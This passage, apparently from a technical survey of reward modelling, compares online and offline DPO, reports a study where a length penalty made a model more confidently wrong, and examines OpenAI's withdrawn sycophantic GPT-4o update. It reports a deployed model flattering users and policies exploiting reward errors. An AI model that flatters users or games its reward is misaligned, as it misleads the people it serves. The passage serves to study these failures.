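The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model, and online and offline DPO used the same loss and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

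This is puzzling because the reward model can't contain information that was not in the comparisons. In theory, the two approaches should give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Extra samples might make the search for a good policy easier. But nearly tripling the number of training examples in online DPO barely changed the win rate.
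- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online DPO still improved on offline DPO when all the compared summaries came from the starting model.
- Reward models might generalise better to new responses. They did pick better summaries from a batch than DPO's implicit reward did, but they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the original kind, so the advantage does not depend on unfamiliar responses.

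They conclude that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. As evidence, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement.

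If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. They tested this with two-word summaries, and online DPO improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. Online DPO gave no improvement when they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. Checking a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it.

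A policy class that is too small could produce similar results. Because a policy must also assign values to unfinished responses, the same network can be large enough to score summaries but too small to generate them. Limiting summaries to two words makes the policy's task much easier, while using ROUGE-L makes the reward model's task hard as well as the policy's. Shi and colleagues cite the summarisation experiments as support for their theory.

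More data could distinguish the two explanations. If the policy merely needs more comparisons than the reward model does, the gap should eventually close, but if the policy class is too limited, the gap would remain. Swamy and colleagues found a roughly constant gap as they varied the amount of training data. They suggest that even the full data set is far too small for the policy to catch up. That is plausible, but a limited policy class would also produce a constant gap, so this experiment doesn't settle the question.

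The reference policy can also affect the result. Yang and colleagues reversed the preferences in some of their comparisons and used these to corrupt the reference policy, then ran DPO on the remaining correct ones. DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 16.8% with 20% of the comparisons reversed, 15.0% with 30% and 15.4% with 40%, all lower than without corruption. The network was the same size throughout, so a smaller policy class can't explain the decline. However, reversing more comparisons also left fewer correct ones for DPO, which could have contributed.

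### Removing one known error from a reward model

Developers often correct a known error in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, by subtracting a penalty. The corrected reward can still be wrong in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of training a model on such a reward in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response, with four seeds per setting.

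| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

The model's stated confidence became less informative, as the probability that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) showed no significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

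Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty shifted optimisation from length to confidence, because expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may also have removed useful content, since a longer answer gives a model more room to reason. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correcting one error can do harm, but weaker evidence that a second error in the reward model caused that harm.

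They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't generally show whether such a correction will help. Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to length, confidence and quality, while the true reward is quality alone. If these features are normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference policy, removing length from the reward changes the average of each other feature by

−(its correlation with length) / τ,

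where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. With τ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, the correction lowers average quality by 0.5. If the correlation is −0.5, the same correction raises quality by 0.5. The reward model is identical in both cases, so it gets identical scores on any fixed set of test responses, even if the testers know the true reward. The outcome depends on the policy that the developer trains, much as the coefficient on clarity earlier depended on how often clear answers were also accurate.

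Published corrections show the same gap between test results and actual use. Lamparth and colleagues applied one method of removing length bias to five reward models. Across all responses pooled together, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. However, a reward model is usually used to compare responses to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four strongest models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them the new correlation with length was stronger than the original one.

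They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without shifting another. Twelve of the works reported better results from the trained policy but lacked the necessary measurements of other features. The researchers recommend training or selecting responses with the corrected reward, using at least two reference policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

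### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In May, it explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

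Testing did not prevent the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, OpenAI had asked testers to focus on tone and style and had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users responded well to the update in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, and OpenAI launched it. User approval was part of both the reward and the decision to launch, so the A/B tests were poorly suited to revealing that users approved of flattery.

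The episode shows that a change to the reward can cause unwanted behaviour in a widely used system, but it can't show whether the cause was a wrong model class, bad data, too little data or over-optimisation. Any of these could have produced the flattery, and telling them apart would require training runs that change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | How it could produce flattery | Training run that would test it |
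|---|---|---|
| Wrong model class | The reward model can't distinguish flattery from help | A larger reward model with the same data |
| Bad data | A thumbs-up records immediate approval, not lasting benefit | The same update without the ratings |
| Too little data | Few comparisons include a flattering answer that is worse | More comparisons of that kind |
| Over-optimisation | Training magnifies a small error in the reward | The same reward with less training |

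OpenAI's explanation points mainly to bad data and the balance between reward signals, but the company called it an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed. Even the runs in the table might not identify the cause. Removing the ratings would also restore the influence of the primary reward signal, so an improvement would not show whether the ratings were flawed or just had too much weight. Training for less time would probably reduce the flattery whichever of the four causes was responsible, because a policy that stays closer to its starting point has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.
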